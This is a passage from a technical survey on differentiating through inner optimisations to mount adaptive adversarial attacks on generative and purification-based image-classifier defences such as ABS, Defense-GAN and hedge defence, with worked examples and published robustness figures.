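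Averages have some theoretical support. For a maximum of convex functions, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) gives the set of generalised slopes at a tie as all weighted averages of the tied gradients (their convex hull). The losses in an attack on ABS aren't convex, and an equal average won't always raise every tied loss, but it is a sensible direction to try.

The same issue arises in adversarial training, where the inner problem is a maximum over perturbations and the developer changes the weights to lower it. Mądry and colleagues concluded from Danskin's theorem that the gradient at any one worst perturbation gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes a 2023 objection by Latorre and colleagues. If several perturbations are equally bad, a step that helps against one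 can make another worse, so the worst-case loss may rise. Their remedy is to approximate the best direction using a finite set of worst perturbations.

An attacker can apply this idea to ABS by keeping several good codes for the true class and choosing a step that raises the loss for all of them. The 8,000 random starts supply these codes with little extra computation. Exact ties are rare, but a finite step can cross a near tie with the same result.

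### When the search has not converged

If the search stops short of the minimum, the search term is no longer zero and the fixed-latent gradient leaves it out. The table extends the earlier two-step search for class A, which starts at z = 0 with a step size of 0.1, and gives the derivative of its loss with respect to the first pixel:

| Inner steps T | Fixed-latent gradient at z_T | Derivative of the stopped procedure | Derivative of the ideal minimum |
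|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.300 | 0.906 | 0.400 |
| 5 | 0.780 | 0.490 | 0.400 |
| 10 | 0.490 | 0.405 | 0.400 |
| 20 | 0.405 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

After five steps the search has reached only z = 0.61, and the fixed-latent gradient is about 60% larger than the derivative of the procedure the defence runs.

*Super-efficiency of automatic differentiation for functions defined as a minimum* (Ablin, Peyré and Moreau, 2020) gives general error rates, measured against the gradient at the ideal minimum. The error of the fixed-latent gradient is at most a constant times the distance from z_T to z*, where the constant is the maximum rate at which ∂g/∂x can change with z. In the two-pixel model, the constant is 2 and the distance after five steps is 0.19, which accounts for the error of 0.38. Unrolling the search gives an error roughly proportional to the square of that distance.

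For gradient descent on a strongly convex loss (one that curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere), each inner step multiplies the distance to the optimum by a factor κ below 1. After T steps, the fixed-latent error shrinks like κ^T, and the unrolled error roughly like T·κ^(2T). Here κ is 0.75.

In the table, each derivative of the stopped procedure equals the fixed-latent gradient at twice the number of steps. Ablin and colleagues prove this doubling for gradient descent on least-squares problems. An attacker facing the five-step defence could therefore run ten steps, freeze the code and obtain the defence's exact derivative without storing the intermediate steps. With a neural decoder, the loss is not quadratic in the code, so this method would be approximate at best.

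Ablin and colleagues also cite estimates that unrolling typically takes two to three times as long as running the search alone. If each inner step shrinks the distance to the optimum by a constant factor, they recommend using the extra time for a longer search and taking the fixed-latent gradient.

They recommend unrolling for searches that converge more slowly, if memory allows. A noisy search with a constant step size ρ never settles completely, so the fixed-latent error levels off at a value proportional to √ρ and the unrolled error at one proportional to ρ. When ρ is small, this difference is large, and searching for longer does not remove it.

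It is uncertain how well this theory carries over to ABS. The theory assumes a single minimum and well-behaved second derivatives, which a deep decoder can satisfy only near one particular minimum, if at all. The rates are for gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent, whereas ABS uses Adam. Schott and colleagues say their search generally comes very close to the global minimum, because the latent space is smooth and low-dimensional and the search begins with brute-force sampling. If so, the fixed-latent gradient should be nearly exact for ABS as they ran it.

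A wrong gradient doesn't always harm the attack. After five inner steps in the two-pixel model, the fixed-latent gradient of the margin is (1.22, −0.73). It is 24% shorter than the converged gradient (1.6, −0.96) but points the same way, because both classes' searches fall short of their optima by the same proportion. Real decoders lack this symmetry. If class B's search had converged while class A's was still at z = 0, the first component would have been 2 − 2 = 0, and the attack would not have changed the first pixel.

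*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) similarly warns that, in adversarial training, substantially suboptimal inner solutions can make the outer update misleading. An evaluator should therefore check the inner gradient for each class separately, because an average over classes can hide one search that has barely moved.

### Which other generative classifiers qualify

A defence similar to ABS satisfies the conditions. *Adversarially Robust Classification by Conditional Generative Model Inversion* (Alirezaei and Tasdizen, 2022) replaces the ten decoders with one generator that takes the class as an extra input. The defence runs ten searches of 200 steps for each class and predicts the class with the smallest sum of reconstruction distance and penalty. Alirezaei and Tasdizen argue that their model does not obfuscate gradients, because the image appears directly in the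 decision rule and supplies a usable gradient even if the derivative through the generator is unreliable.

The envelope theorem supports that conclusion and simplifies the derivation. The paper's gradient formula is for the distance alone and includes a factor for how the reconstruction changes with the image. If the attacker differentiates the full loss, including the penalty, that factor drops out at convergence.

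The loss in Alirezaei and Tasdizen's white-box attack is a weaker point. The attack tries to increase the average of max(0, 1 − S(y) + S(i)) over the wrong classes i, where S is a class's score and y is the true class. If the true class leads every other class by more than 1, all the terms are flat at zero and the attack has no gradient to follow. Whether this happens depends on the scale of the scores. The plain margin has no such flat region.

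E-ABS, which An Ju and David Wagner proposed in 2020, extends ABS beyond handwritten digits. Ju's thesis, *Generative Models as a Robust Alternative for Image Classification*, describes two obstacles for generative classifiers on complex images. A generator that is too powerful can reconstruct images unlike any it was trained on, and the results depend heavily on how the classifier measures similarity between images. Chen and colleagues saw the first problem in ABS itself. When they enlarged the latent code, a decoder trained on one digit could reproduce another, and the model became easier to fool.

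The fixed-latent gradient remains correct under a new similarity measure if the search minimises that measure and the classifier compares the resulting minima, because the theorem still applies. The attacker then has to differentiate the measure instead of simply subtracting two pictures. If the search and the final comparison use different measures, the gradient must include the search term again.

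This happens in some classifiers that look very similar to ABS. The classifier in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2023) also scores each class by a bound on the image's likelihood, which it computes with a diffusion model. Before scoring, however, it adjusts the image to increase its overall likelihood, without regard to class. The inner objective is that overall likelihood, while the scores are likelihoods for individual classes, so a flat inner objective does not make the scores flat.

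Ablin and colleagues show that in this general situation, the fixed-latent formula fails to estimate the gradient even if the search is perfect. Chen, Dong and colleagues instead used BPDA and exact gradients through the adjustment, and reported 75.67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

*Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers* (2025) studies classifiers that fit a small neural network to each input, mapping coordinates to signal values, and then classify the fitted weights. Unlike in ABS, the class scores depend on the weights and not on how well the network fits the input, so freezing the weights would leave no gradient. A white-box attacker therefore has to backpropagate through the fitting loop, which takes a lot of computation. The paper attributes the classifiers' relative robustness against gradient attacks to obfuscation in that loop.

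## Differentiating through the search

Defense-GAN, most purifiers and the weight-space classifiers feed the search result into a further computation, so the attacker needs the search term of the chain rule, (∂h/∂z)(dz*/dx). The attacker can compute this term by unrolling, which differentiates the steps of the search, or by implicit differentiation, which uses only the minimum.

### A search of one step

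Ordinary backpropagation is enough to differentiate through a search with a single differentiable step. Qian and colleagues proposed a one-step purifier in 2021 that uses a discriminator beside the classifier, with one output that separates clean images from adversarial ones. The purifying step changes each channel by at most 16/255 so that the discriminator rates the image as cleaner. They reported an accuracy of 65.07%, which they measured by computing perturbations on several static models and trying them on the full defence. Under ordinary backpropagation, accuracy fell to 12.6%.

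Croce and colleagues found that perturbations computed on the defence's own static model did less damage than perturbations from a different adversarially trained network. They took this as a sign that the static model obfuscated its gradients, and raised the number of restarts to 100. The static model alone kept 7.7% accuracy under APGD. Purification therefore added about five points, and the 52-point gap between the reported and corrected figures came from weak attacks.

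### Unrolling a longer search

Suppose the search uses gradient descent with step size η, so that z_{t+1} = z_t − η∇_z g(z_t; x). Write J_t for the derivative of z_t with respect to the image. Differentiating the update gives a recursion for J_t:

J_{t+1} = A_t J_t + B_t, where A_t = I − η∇²_zz g and B_t = −η∇²_zx g

B_t is the direct effect of the image on step t, and A_t carries forward the image's effect on earlier steps. In the two-pixel model, class A's update with a step size of 0.1 is z_{t+1} = 0.75z_t + 0.2x₁. If the search starts at z = 0, the derivative with respect to the first pixel is 0.2 after one step, 0.35 after two and 0.61 after five. With more steps it approaches 0.8, the derivative of z*.

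If the defence stops at step five, the attacker needs the derivative 0.61. Suppose a second classifier takes z as its input and changes its label when z falls below 0.55. With x₁ = 1, the five-step search ends at 0.610. An attacker using the derivative 0.61 lowers the first pixel by 0.099 and reaches the threshold. An attacker using 0.8 lowers it by only 0.075, and the deployed search returns 0.564, which is above the threshold. Another attack step would correct that error, because with one latent variable the two derivatives differ only in size. With many latent variables, they can also lead the attacker to change the image in different directions, and more attack steps don't correct that.

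For a CIFAR-10 image and a code of 64 numbers, the matrix J_t has 196,608 entries. An attacker could update it at each step of the search, but for an input of N numbers this takes N times as long as backpropagation, according to *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization* (Shaban, Cheng and colleagues, 2018). Backpropagation never needs the whole matrix. It starts from the vector v = ∂h/∂z at the end of the search and, at each step back, adds B_tᵀv to the image gradient and then replaces v with A_tᵀv.

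The backward pass needs every z_t, in reverse order, so memory grows with the number of steps. The software normally also keeps the generator's activations for each step, which take up far more memory than the codes. Checkpointing reduces memory use by storing one code every √T steps and recomputing the steps in between when the backward pass reaches them. For the 200 steps of Defense-GAN, that means keeping about 14 stored codes and one stretch of about 14 steps in memory at any time. The gradient is still exact, but Shaban and colleagues say the computation time doubles.

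Defense-GAN also searches from ten random codes, but only the best run determines the output. Unless two runs tie, the attacker can unroll the best run and ignore the other nine.

### Products that shrink or grow

Multiplying out the recursion, for a start that does not depend on the image, gives a sum:

J_T = B_{T−1} + A_{T−1}B_{T−2} + A_{T−1}A_{T−2}B_{T−3} + …

Chen and colleagues decided against full unrolling partly because they expected the gradient to vanish over a long search, as it can in a recurrent network. This worry seems overstated for Defense-GAN. The image enters every step through the reconstruction error, so the last step contributes B_{T−1} even if the contributions of earlier steps vanish. In the two-pixel model, the first of five steps contributes 0.06 to the derivative and the last contributes 0.2. With a hundred steps, the first contributes a negligible amount, but the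 total derivative is 0.8.

If the image supplies only the starting point of the search, as in some purifiers, every B_t is zero. J_T is then the product of all the A_t, so the gradient can vanish.

Products can also grow, because A_t has a factor above 1 in any direction where the inner objective curves downwards. A search through a neural decoder may cross such a region and then settle, but by then the derivative is very large. This derivative may be correct, because nearby images do lead to different codes. But it is accurate only for tiny changes to the image, so it is a poor guide for an attack that moves each channel by one or two levels.

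*The Curse of Unrolling* (Scieur, Gidel and colleagues, 2022) shows that, even on a simple quadratic objective, z_t can approach z* steadily while J_t moves away from dz*/dx. Let c be the condition number, the ratio of the greatest curvature to the least. With the step size that gives the fastest long-run convergence, the bound on the error in J_t can rise for about c steps and reach roughly c times the initial error. A smaller step size can avoid the rise, but the search then converges more slowly.

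*Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* (Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs, 2026) extended the analysis beyond quadratics. If each step shrinks distances by a factor ρ, the paper's bound on the derivative's error after t steps contains a term proportional to t·ρ^(t−1), which may grow before it decays. This is an upper bound, so the error itself need not grow.

Both papers measure the error against the derivative at the ideal minimum, but an attacker often doesn't want that derivative. If a defence stops its search while the error is still rising, the unrolled gradient is exact for the deployed defence. The rising error is a problem for an attacker who unrolls a short search as a substitute for a long one.

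### Leaving out the early steps

Truncation backpropagates through only the last K steps and treats the code before them as a constant. Shaban and colleagues prove that the error shrinks exponentially with K if the inner objective is strongly convex and the step size is small enough. In the two-pixel model, truncating a converged search to its last five steps gives 0.8 × (1 − 0.75⁵) = 0.61. This matches the figure for the five-step defence, but the correct answer for the converged search is 0.8.

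Truncation can also change the gradient's direction. Suppose a second latent variable has a tenth of the curvature of the first. Five steps capture 76% of the derivative for the first variable but only 12% for the second, so the attack gives little weight to changes that act through the second. An attacker can check for this by doubling K and measuring the angle between the old and new gradients.

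Under stronger assumptions, Shaban and colleagues show that even K = 1 gives a direction that improves the outer objective. One sufficient condition is that the outer objective doesn't depend directly on the outer variable, here the image. Defense-GAN's classification loss meets this condition, but a model's loss doesn't if its read-out also takes the image as input. They construct a case that violates the condition, in which optimisation with truncated gradients never reaches a stationary point. In their experiments on hyperparameter tuning and meta-learning, which are easier problems than attacking a defence, truncated gradients often did about as well as exact ones in half the time.

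Besides saving memory, truncation leaves out the early codes. These are the furthest from z*, so their A_t and B_t differ most from those at the minimum. Mehmood and colleagues show that leaving them out weakens the term that causes the initial rise in error. Truncation also leaves more computation for forward steps. If a backward step takes three times as long as a forward step, 800 forward and 400 backward steps take as long as 500 of each. Starting each search near its solution has a similar effect, because the search skips the early steps. These savings suit a defence whose search converges, but they change the function under attack if the defence stops after a fixed number of steps from a given start.

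### Implicit differentiation

At a minimum, ∇_z g(z*(x); x) = 0. This holds for every image near x, so the derivative of the left side with respect to x is also zero:

H · dz*/dx + M = 0, which gives dz*/dx = −H⁻¹M

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of g with respect to z, and M is the matrix of mixed derivatives ∇²_zx g. In the two-pixel model, H is 2.5 and M is −2 for the first pixel, so the formula gives 0.8. The starting point, step size and number of steps do not appear in the formula.

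The attacker can avoid inverting H by solving Hu = v, where v is again ∂h/∂z, and using −Mᵀu as the image gradient. Conjugate gradients, a standard method for such equations, uses only products of H with a vector, which software can compute without writing H out. Without rounding errors, it would finish within d iterations for a code of d numbers.

Shaban and colleagues show that, for a converged search, truncated backpropagation through K steps computes the first K terms of a power series for the inverse Hessian. The remaining error shrinks like (1 − 1/c)^K, where c is the condition number, compared with (1 − 1/√c)^K for conjugate gradients. With c = 100 and K = 20, these factors are 0.82 and 0.12. Shaban and colleagues therefore prefer conjugate gradients when the exact minimum is available. They point out that when it isn't, the implicit formula gives no control over the error and may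 not even give a direction of improvement.

The formula also shows how Defense-GAN's search changes a perturbation. Let D be the derivative of the generator's output with respect to the code. If the generator reproduces the image almost exactly, H is close to 2DᵀD, and M is −2Dᵀ. The derivative of the reconstructed image with respect to the input is then approximately D(DᵀD)⁻¹Dᵀ. This matrix projects the perturbation onto the changes that the generator can make. With 32 latent variables and 1,024 pixels, the search keeps at most 32 independent directions and discards the rest of the perturbation.

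The derivation breaks down if H is singular. Suppose one latent variable has no effect on the picture, and the inner objective has no penalty on the code. A line of codes is then equally good, the curvature along it is zero, and where the search ends on the line depends on where it started. Defense-GAN's scores are unaffected, because every code on the line gives the same picture. MoG-VAE classifies the code itself, so its scores could depend on which of these codes the search returned, and the formula cannot give their gradient.

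The usual fix is damping, which adds a small multiple of the identity to H. In the two-pixel model, adding 0.5 to H lowers the derivative from 0.8 to 0.67. With several latent variables, damping shrinks the derivative most along low-curvature directions, the same bias as truncation.

The formula also requires the search to end at a minimum. For the five-step defence, it still gives 0.8, although the derivative of the deployed defence is 0.61. At a saddle point the curvature is negative in some direction, and conjugate gradients can fail because the method assumes positive curvature. If the search ends on the edge of a permitted region, the inner gradient need not be zero, and the attacker has to differentiate the conditions for a constrained minimum instead.

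Even close to a minimum, an accurate gradient is harder to obtain than it was for ABS. Ablin and colleagues show that if the scores depend on the minimiser, the errors of the unrolled and implicit gradients shrink only in proportion to the distance between z_T and z*. The errors shrink with the square of that distance only if the scores are optimal values.

*Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers* compares these gradients on one system, which fits a code of 512 numbers to each image in ten steps and classifies the code. The "short search" attack in the table starts from the clean image's code, takes five steps and backpropagates through all five. The "segments" attack runs all ten steps but backpropagates only within stretches of five. The table gives accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, where the classifier scores 89.1% on clean images.

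| Budget (maximum norm) | Full unrolling | Short search | Segments | Implicit | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/256 | 67.0% | 64.0% | 65.8% | 79.2% | 64.5% |
| 16/256 | 54.0% | 44.0% | 43.8% | 74.5% | 35.1% |
| 32/256 | 48.0% | 37.0% | 34.1% | 69.0% | 5.0% |

The paper attributes the implicit attack's weakness to searches that stop before reaching a minimum, which is plausible when they run for only ten steps. The attack also used a different solver, L-BFGS, for up to 20 iterations, so it computed perturbations for a search that the classifier doesn't run.

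The explanation for full unrolling, vanishing gradients, is less convincing because the search has only ten steps and the image enters each one. The exact derivative might instead be accurate over too small a range to guide whole attack steps. Measuring the gradient's size at each inner step would help separate the two explanations. Whatever the cause, AutoAttack's 5.0% at the largest budget means all four gradients badly overstated the classifier's robustness.

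Implicit differentiation saved memory here but was slower. With it, 100 attack steps took 14.0 seconds per image, compared with 9.8 for full unrolling and 2.5 for the short search. Full unrolling was infeasible for a version that classifies three-dimensional shapes after 500 fitting steps.

### Equilibrium models

Deep equilibrium models are designed to use implicit differentiation. As *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) explains, applying a block of L layers K times is equivalent to a network K × L layers deep, and unrolling it takes memory proportional to K. To compute the implicit gradient, which avoids this memory growth, the attacker solves u = (∂f/∂z)ᵀu + v for u and then computes the image gradient as (∂f/∂x)ᵀu.

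An ordinary deep equilibrium model is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium for every input. *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* (Sato, 2026) restructures the model so that both the forward and backward iterations are guaranteed to converge. This made the model up to 4.75 times faster on CIFAR-10, with a small loss of accuracy. The guarantee would remove the main reason to distrust the implicit gradient, but it is not evidence of robustness.

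Even with a converged solver, the attacker has to differentiate the state the defence classifies from. Yang and colleagues tested a defence that stops the solver early and classifies from an intermediate state. On a model trained with 50 solver steps, the defence had 86.98% clean accuracy and 75.25% accuracy under PGD using the gradient at the final state. PGD using gradients for intermediate states reduced accuracy to 12.44%. Yang and colleagues estimated those gradients by updating u alongside z during the forward pass and using the value of u after a few steps.

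Yang and colleagues describe adversarially trained equilibrium models as competitive with ordinary networks of similar size. Using the lower of the PGD and AutoAttack accuracies for each model, their larger model reached 51.70%, against 52.19% for a comparable ordinary network, and their smaller one reached 47.12%, against 48.51%. The equilibrium search therefore brought no visible gain. The figures for the equilibrium models may also be too high, since the attacks on intermediate states used approximate gradients. In many tests, ten-step PGD did more damage than AutoAttack, which Yang and colleagues attribute partly to the inaccurate gradients.

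### The inversion attack

Chen and colleagues designed their inversion attack for defences that search a generator's latent space. It looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, by minimising

‖x − x′‖² + λ · max(0, h_y − h_k)

where x is the clean image, x′ the adversarial one, y the true class and k a wrong class. A binary search sets the weight λ. Each update of x′ has four parts:

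1. Search for z* on the current x′ with Adam.
2. Take five gradient steps uphill on the inner objective, starting from z*.
3. Take five plain gradient steps back down, and record them.
4. Backpropagate through the five recorded steps and update x′.

The attacker uses a trial run to choose the step size for the climb and the descent, preferring the largest value at which the descent still returns to z*, because larger steps cover more of the inner objective. In the two-pixel model, five steps of size 0.1 capture 76% of the derivative of z*, and five of size 0.2 capture 97%.

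Chen and colleagues support the method with a theorem adapted from the work of Shaban and colleagues. In the notation used above, it reads

dz*/dx = Σ AᵗB for t = 0, 1, 2, …

and the attack's gradient is approximately the part of this sum up to t = T′, where T′ is the number of steps climbed. The theorem assumes that z* is optimal, that the step size times the greatest curvature is at most 1, and that the climb ends near z*. It doesn't bound the terms left out. In a direction with very little curvature, A is close to 1 and the terms hardly shrink, so five steps may capture only a small part of the derivative.

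The first assumption also makes the uphill steps unnecessary. At an exact minimum the inner gradient is zero, so these steps would leave z where it is, and five recorded steps from z* would give the same gradient. The uphill steps have an effect only if the search stopped before converging; otherwise, the attack amounts to five-step truncation with a tuned step size.

An encoder shortens the search in the first part. Before the attack, Chen and colleagues train it to predict a code that reproduces a given picture, using pictures that the generator makes from random mixtures of two codes. The attack uses the prediction only as a starting point, because the encoder's code is usually too far from z* to give an accurate gradient. The search on Defense-GAN then takes 150 steps instead of 300, which makes the attack about twice as fast as their BPDA baseline. The baseline could use the same encoder,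 so the saving is not evidence that the inversion attack's gradient is better.

Implicit differentiation would have been an informative comparison, but Chen and colleagues decided against it because inverting the Hessian at every update is slow when the code is long. Their codes had at most 64 numbers, though, so conjugate gradients would have needed at most 64 Hessian-vector products, roughly as much computation as the search itself.

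The experiments used 100 images and two classes per dataset: the digits 3 and 5 from MNIST, and planes and horses from CIFAR-10. On both datasets, the inversion attack reduced accuracy more than the other attacks did at the same distortion. The table gives the mean Euclidean distortion on MNIST. Pixel values ranged from −1 to 1, so the distances are twice what they would be on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

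| Latent variables | Defense-GAN, inversion attack | Defense-GAN, BPDA | ABS, inversion attack | ABS, latent descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.76 | 11.60 | 4.85 | 6.16 |
| 16 | 5.64 | 9.24 | 4.14 | 5.65 |
| 32 | 5.57 | 7.13 | 3.90 | 5.34 |

Against Defense-GAN, BPDA takes the classifier's gradient at the reconstructed image and applies it directly to the input image. It performs poorly when the latent code is short, which Chen and colleagues attribute to its assumption that the adversarial image lies close to what the generator can produce. The projection derived above suggests that the harm comes from changes that don't affect the reconstruction. With eight latent variables, at most eight directions in the image affect it. BPDA also changes the image in other directions, which adds distortion without affecting the prediction.

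The inversion attack's second starting image may also have helped, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the gradient. But that image comes from the generator, so it should help less when the code is short and the generator less flexible. The gap is widest for short codes, which suggests that the gradient accounts for much of it.

The same reasoning doesn't extend to ABS, where the search term vanishes at the optimum. In the table, the gap on Defense-GAN narrows from 5.84 to 1.56 as the code grows, while the gap on ABS stays between 1.31 and 1.51.

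Unrolling could have helped if the searches on ABS stopped too early, but neither was especially short, with 200 steps in the inversion attack and 350 in latent descent. The encoder may also have led the attack to better codes, and so to a more accurate margin between the classes.

The choice of baseline could produce a gap this large even if the search term contributed nothing. On ABS with 32 latent variables, latent descent needed 37% more distortion than the inversion attack. In the two-pixel model, leaving out the true class's half of the margin gradient was enough to make the perturbation 67% longer.

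## Replacing the gradient of the search with an approximation

Unrolling helps little if the search steps have no useful derivative, and implicit differentiation fails if the search stops far from a minimum. In either case, the attacker can still run the real defence on the forward pass and replace the search with a differentiable approximation on the backward pass only. Athalye and colleagues introduced this technique as the backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

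### The identity as a stand-in

The commonest stand-in is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. Suppose a purifier turns the image x into p(x) and passes it to a classifier C. The attacker runs the purifier, computes the gradient of the loss at p(x), and applies it to x:

∇ₓ L( C(p(x)), y ) ≈ ∇ᵤ L( C(u), y ) at u = p(x)

BPDA can replace the purifier with the identity function on the backward pass, on the assumption that the purifier's output stays close to its input and the two derivatives are therefore similar. Each gradient is slightly wrong, so BPDA often needs more attack steps than an exact gradient would. The forward pass must still use the real purifier. When Athalye and colleagues replaced PixelDefend's purifier on both passes, the attack was completely ineffective.

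In the two-pixel model, class A's search returns the reconstruction (0.8x₁, 0). If a defence passes this reconstruction to a second classifier, an attack that approximates the search's gradient with the identity's uses a derivative of 1 for both pixels. The correct values are 0.8 for the first pixel and 0 for the second, because class A can only produce 0 there.

Using 1 instead of 0.8 only changes the length of the step, but changing the second pixel wastes part of the perturbation. If the second classifier's loss rises equally with both pixels of the reconstruction, BPDA changes both input pixels equally, and only the change to the first has any effect. The perturbation is then 41% longer than necessary under Euclidean distance. Under the maximum norm, the wasted change does no harm because the limit applies to each pixel separately.

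However, BPDA can fail outright when an attack keeps only the signs of the gradient, as attacks in the maximum norm usually do. Suppose a generator can produce only images with two equal pixels, so the search replaces both of the input's pixels with their average. If the gradient of the classifier's loss at that image is (1, −0.5), raising the average raises the loss, so the attacker should raise both pixels. BPDA with signs instead raises the first pixel and lowers the second by the same amount, which leaves the average unchanged. BPDA with the full gradient would still raise the average a little.

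The purified image can be written as x + r(x), where x is the input and r is the purifier's correction. The identity gives the exact derivative if r stays constant when x changes, even if r is large and the purified image is far from x. Purifiers that take sign steps meet this condition almost everywhere. If such a purifier lowers a red value of 120 to 118, it will lower 120.1 to 118.1, unless the small change flips a sign. The output therefore changes by the same amount as the input, except in channels that the purifier has clipped at 0 or 255. The approximation becomes less accurate over the larger steps of a real attack, which flip some signs and so change the correction abruptly.

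### BPDA against Defense-GAN

The identity function approximates Defense-GAN less well, because Defense-GAN always outputs an image from its generator. Samangouei and colleagues had attacked it by unrolling the search. Even with no limit on the perturbation, they fooled their strongest model less than 5% of the time and their weakest 30% of the time.

Athalye and colleagues replaced the search with the identity on the backward pass and penalised the Euclidean size of the perturbation. The attack succeeded 45% of the time, leaving the defence with 55% accuracy. The largest successful perturbations had a length of about 4.0, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Attacking the classifier without the defence took an average of 1.45, so a successful attack on the defence could require much more distortion. As the comparison with the inversion attack showed, BPDA does worst when the latent code is short.

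### Purifiers for which the identity was enough

*AID-Purifier* (Hwang, Lee and Rhee, 2021) adds a small discriminator network that estimates from the classifier's activations whether an image is adversarial. On CIFAR-10, the purifier takes ten sign steps of 2 levels each to lower that estimate, staying within 8 levels of the input. For an adversarially trained classifier, Hwang and colleagues reported 52.65% robust accuracy with purification and 51.64% without it.

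Croce and colleagues attacked the complete defence with APGD, using the identity as the approximation, and its accuracy fell to 43.8%. The static model alone had 49.3%, so the purifier made the classifier easier to fool. Perturbations computed on the static model had left the defence with 56.0%, which would have suggested that the purifier helped. On CIFAR-100, a version of the dataset with 100 classes, the defence was also less accurate than the static model, at 18.2% compared with 23.3%.

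The purifier did seem to help on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, where accuracy under attack was 29.1% with it and 10.5% for the static model alone. But this static model was unusually weak, and ordinary adversarial training can produce one with over 40%. A longer attack, with 1,000 steps and ten restarts, lowered the defence's accuracy from 29.1% to 25.0%, and an even longer one might have lowered it further.

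The identity approximation also worked against a purifier with four times as many steps. *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision* (Mao, Chiquier and colleagues, 2021) changes the image to lower a contrastive loss, which is low when the network gives similar features to several cropped and recoloured versions of one image and different features to other images. The lowest accuracy reported for the paper's best model was 63.83%, under perturbations computed on the static model.

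Croce and colleagues replaced the gradient of the search with the identity, and averaged 16 gradients per step because the crops and colours are random. The defence's accuracy fell to 58.4%, one point below the static model's 59.4%. They had to process 50 images at a time instead of the original 512. This probably did little to weaken the defence, since its accuracy on perturbations from the static model was 63.9% with the smaller batch, almost exactly the published figure.

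### Freezing the controls

The identity makes no sense as an approximation when a defence changes the network instead of the image. *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Close-loop Control* (2021) adds an adjustable offset, or control, to the output of each layer. At test time, the defence uses gradient descent to find controls that bring the activations closer to a simplified version produced by a small encoder and decoder. A last forward pass with these controls gives the prediction.

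The developers argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible because it would have to steer the controls towards zero and because the gradient of the optimisation was too hard to calculate. Croce and colleagues reject both arguments, because the defence can fail with controls far from zero and an attacker can approximate the gradient.

The attack held the optimised controls constant and differentiated only the last forward pass. This is the fixed-latent gradient again, which is nonzero here because the image enters the last pass. It is only approximate, because the controls minimise a loss on the activations rather than the class scores.

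Freezing the controls was a good enough approximation for a strong attack. With a budget of 2/255, 20-step PGD perturbations computed on the static model left the defence with 34.5% accuracy. The same attack with frozen controls left 9.5%, and 100 steps of APGD left 5.6%. The static model, which had no adversarial training, already had 0% accuracy under attack.

The original paper reported about 50% at this budget. Croce and colleagues had to train their own network and search for suitable settings, because no trained model was available and some settings were undocumented. Their version was therefore somewhat weaker than the published one even before the adaptive attack, but that difference is much smaller than the drop from 34.5% to 5.6%.

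### Averaging gradients over intermediate images

The identity approximation uses the gradient at the final purified image and ignores the purifier's intermediate images. Croce and colleagues used these intermediate images to attack the defence proposed in *Online Adversarial Purification based on Self-Supervised Learning* (Shi, Holtz and Mishne, 2021).

The version they attacked is the purifier with eleven search radii mentioned earlier. It compares the classifier's outputs for an image and for a flipped and cropped copy, then changes the image in sign steps of 4 levels each to make the outputs agree. It keeps the result with the lowest loss. Shi and colleagues reported 51.02% accuracy against perturbations that a single-step attack had computed on the static model.

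Croce and colleagues ran APGD for 1,000 steps and averaged the classification gradients over the intermediate images:

∇ₓ L ≈ average over t of ∇ᵤ L( C(u), y ) at u = x_t

where x_t is the image after t purification steps. This pushes the whole path towards misclassification, and it reduced the defence's accuracy to 3.7%. The static model had 0%, so the purifier contributed very little. The attack took a lot of computation, with about 110,000 forward and as many backward passes per image for the searches alone.

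Croce and colleagues do not report a result for the plain identity, so it is unclear how much the averaging contributed. It could well have helped, because large sign steps and a choice among eleven radii make the end of the path unstable. A small change to the input can send the purifier to a different final image, and the gradient at the original final image may be a poor guide. An attack that raises the loss along the whole path depends less on where the path ends.

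### Attacking a shorter copy

BPDA removes the search from the backward pass, but the attacker still has to run it forwards at every attack step. This is slow for hedge defence, a purifier that Wu, Pan and colleagues proposed for adversarially trained models in *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* (2021). The purifier starts from a random point near the input and takes 20 sign steps that raise the sum of the cross-entropy losses for all classes.

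Raising this sum moves the predicted probabilities away from equal values. Wu and colleagues argue that adversarial training makes the true class's loss change slowly with the image, while the losses of wrong classes change quickly. An attack on all classes at once should therefore damage a wrong prediction more than a correct one. They reported that hedge defence raised one model's accuracy under AutoAttack from 66.16% to 72.66%.

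They had computed these perturbations on the static model, and some of the gain probably came from AutoAttack, which by default returns the original image whenever it fails to fool the model it attacks. Much of the test therefore consisted of clean images, which the defence mostly classified correctly. When Croce and colleagues reproduced the experiment, they measured an accuracy of 69.2% with the default output and 65.9% with the perturbations that gave the highest loss.

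The adaptive attack ran APGD on the 5-step copy mentioned earlier, which needs 11 forward and backward passes per prediction instead of 41. It used the identity in place of the search's gradient and averaged gradients over four random starts. The table gives robust accuracy for three static models from different publications.

| Static model | Without the defence | With it, perturbations from the static model | With it, perturbations from the 5-step copy | With it, worse of the two for each image |
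|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide network, 2020 | 63.0% | 65.9% | 61.1% | 61.0% |
| Wide network, 2019 | 59.2% | 65.5% | 59.6% | 59.2% |
| Smaller network, 2020 | 45.0% | 54.1% | 45.8% | 45.2% |

Hedge defence appears to add three to nine points of accuracy when tested on perturbations from the static model. Under the more damaging of the two attacks, it lowers the first model's accuracy by two points and leaves the other two almost unchanged. This conclusion holds even if the copy matches the defence poorly, because Croce and colleagues measured every figure on the full defence, and a poor copy would only have weakened the attack.

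Wu and colleagues had tried an adaptive attack equivalent to BPDA, and it reduced the benefit of their defence only slightly on one model. According to Croce and colleagues, that attack didn't account for the random start.

### Merging the two levels into one

All these attacks nest one optimisation inside another. If the attacker could find an adversarial image that the defence leaves unchanged, they would have no inner search to differentiate.

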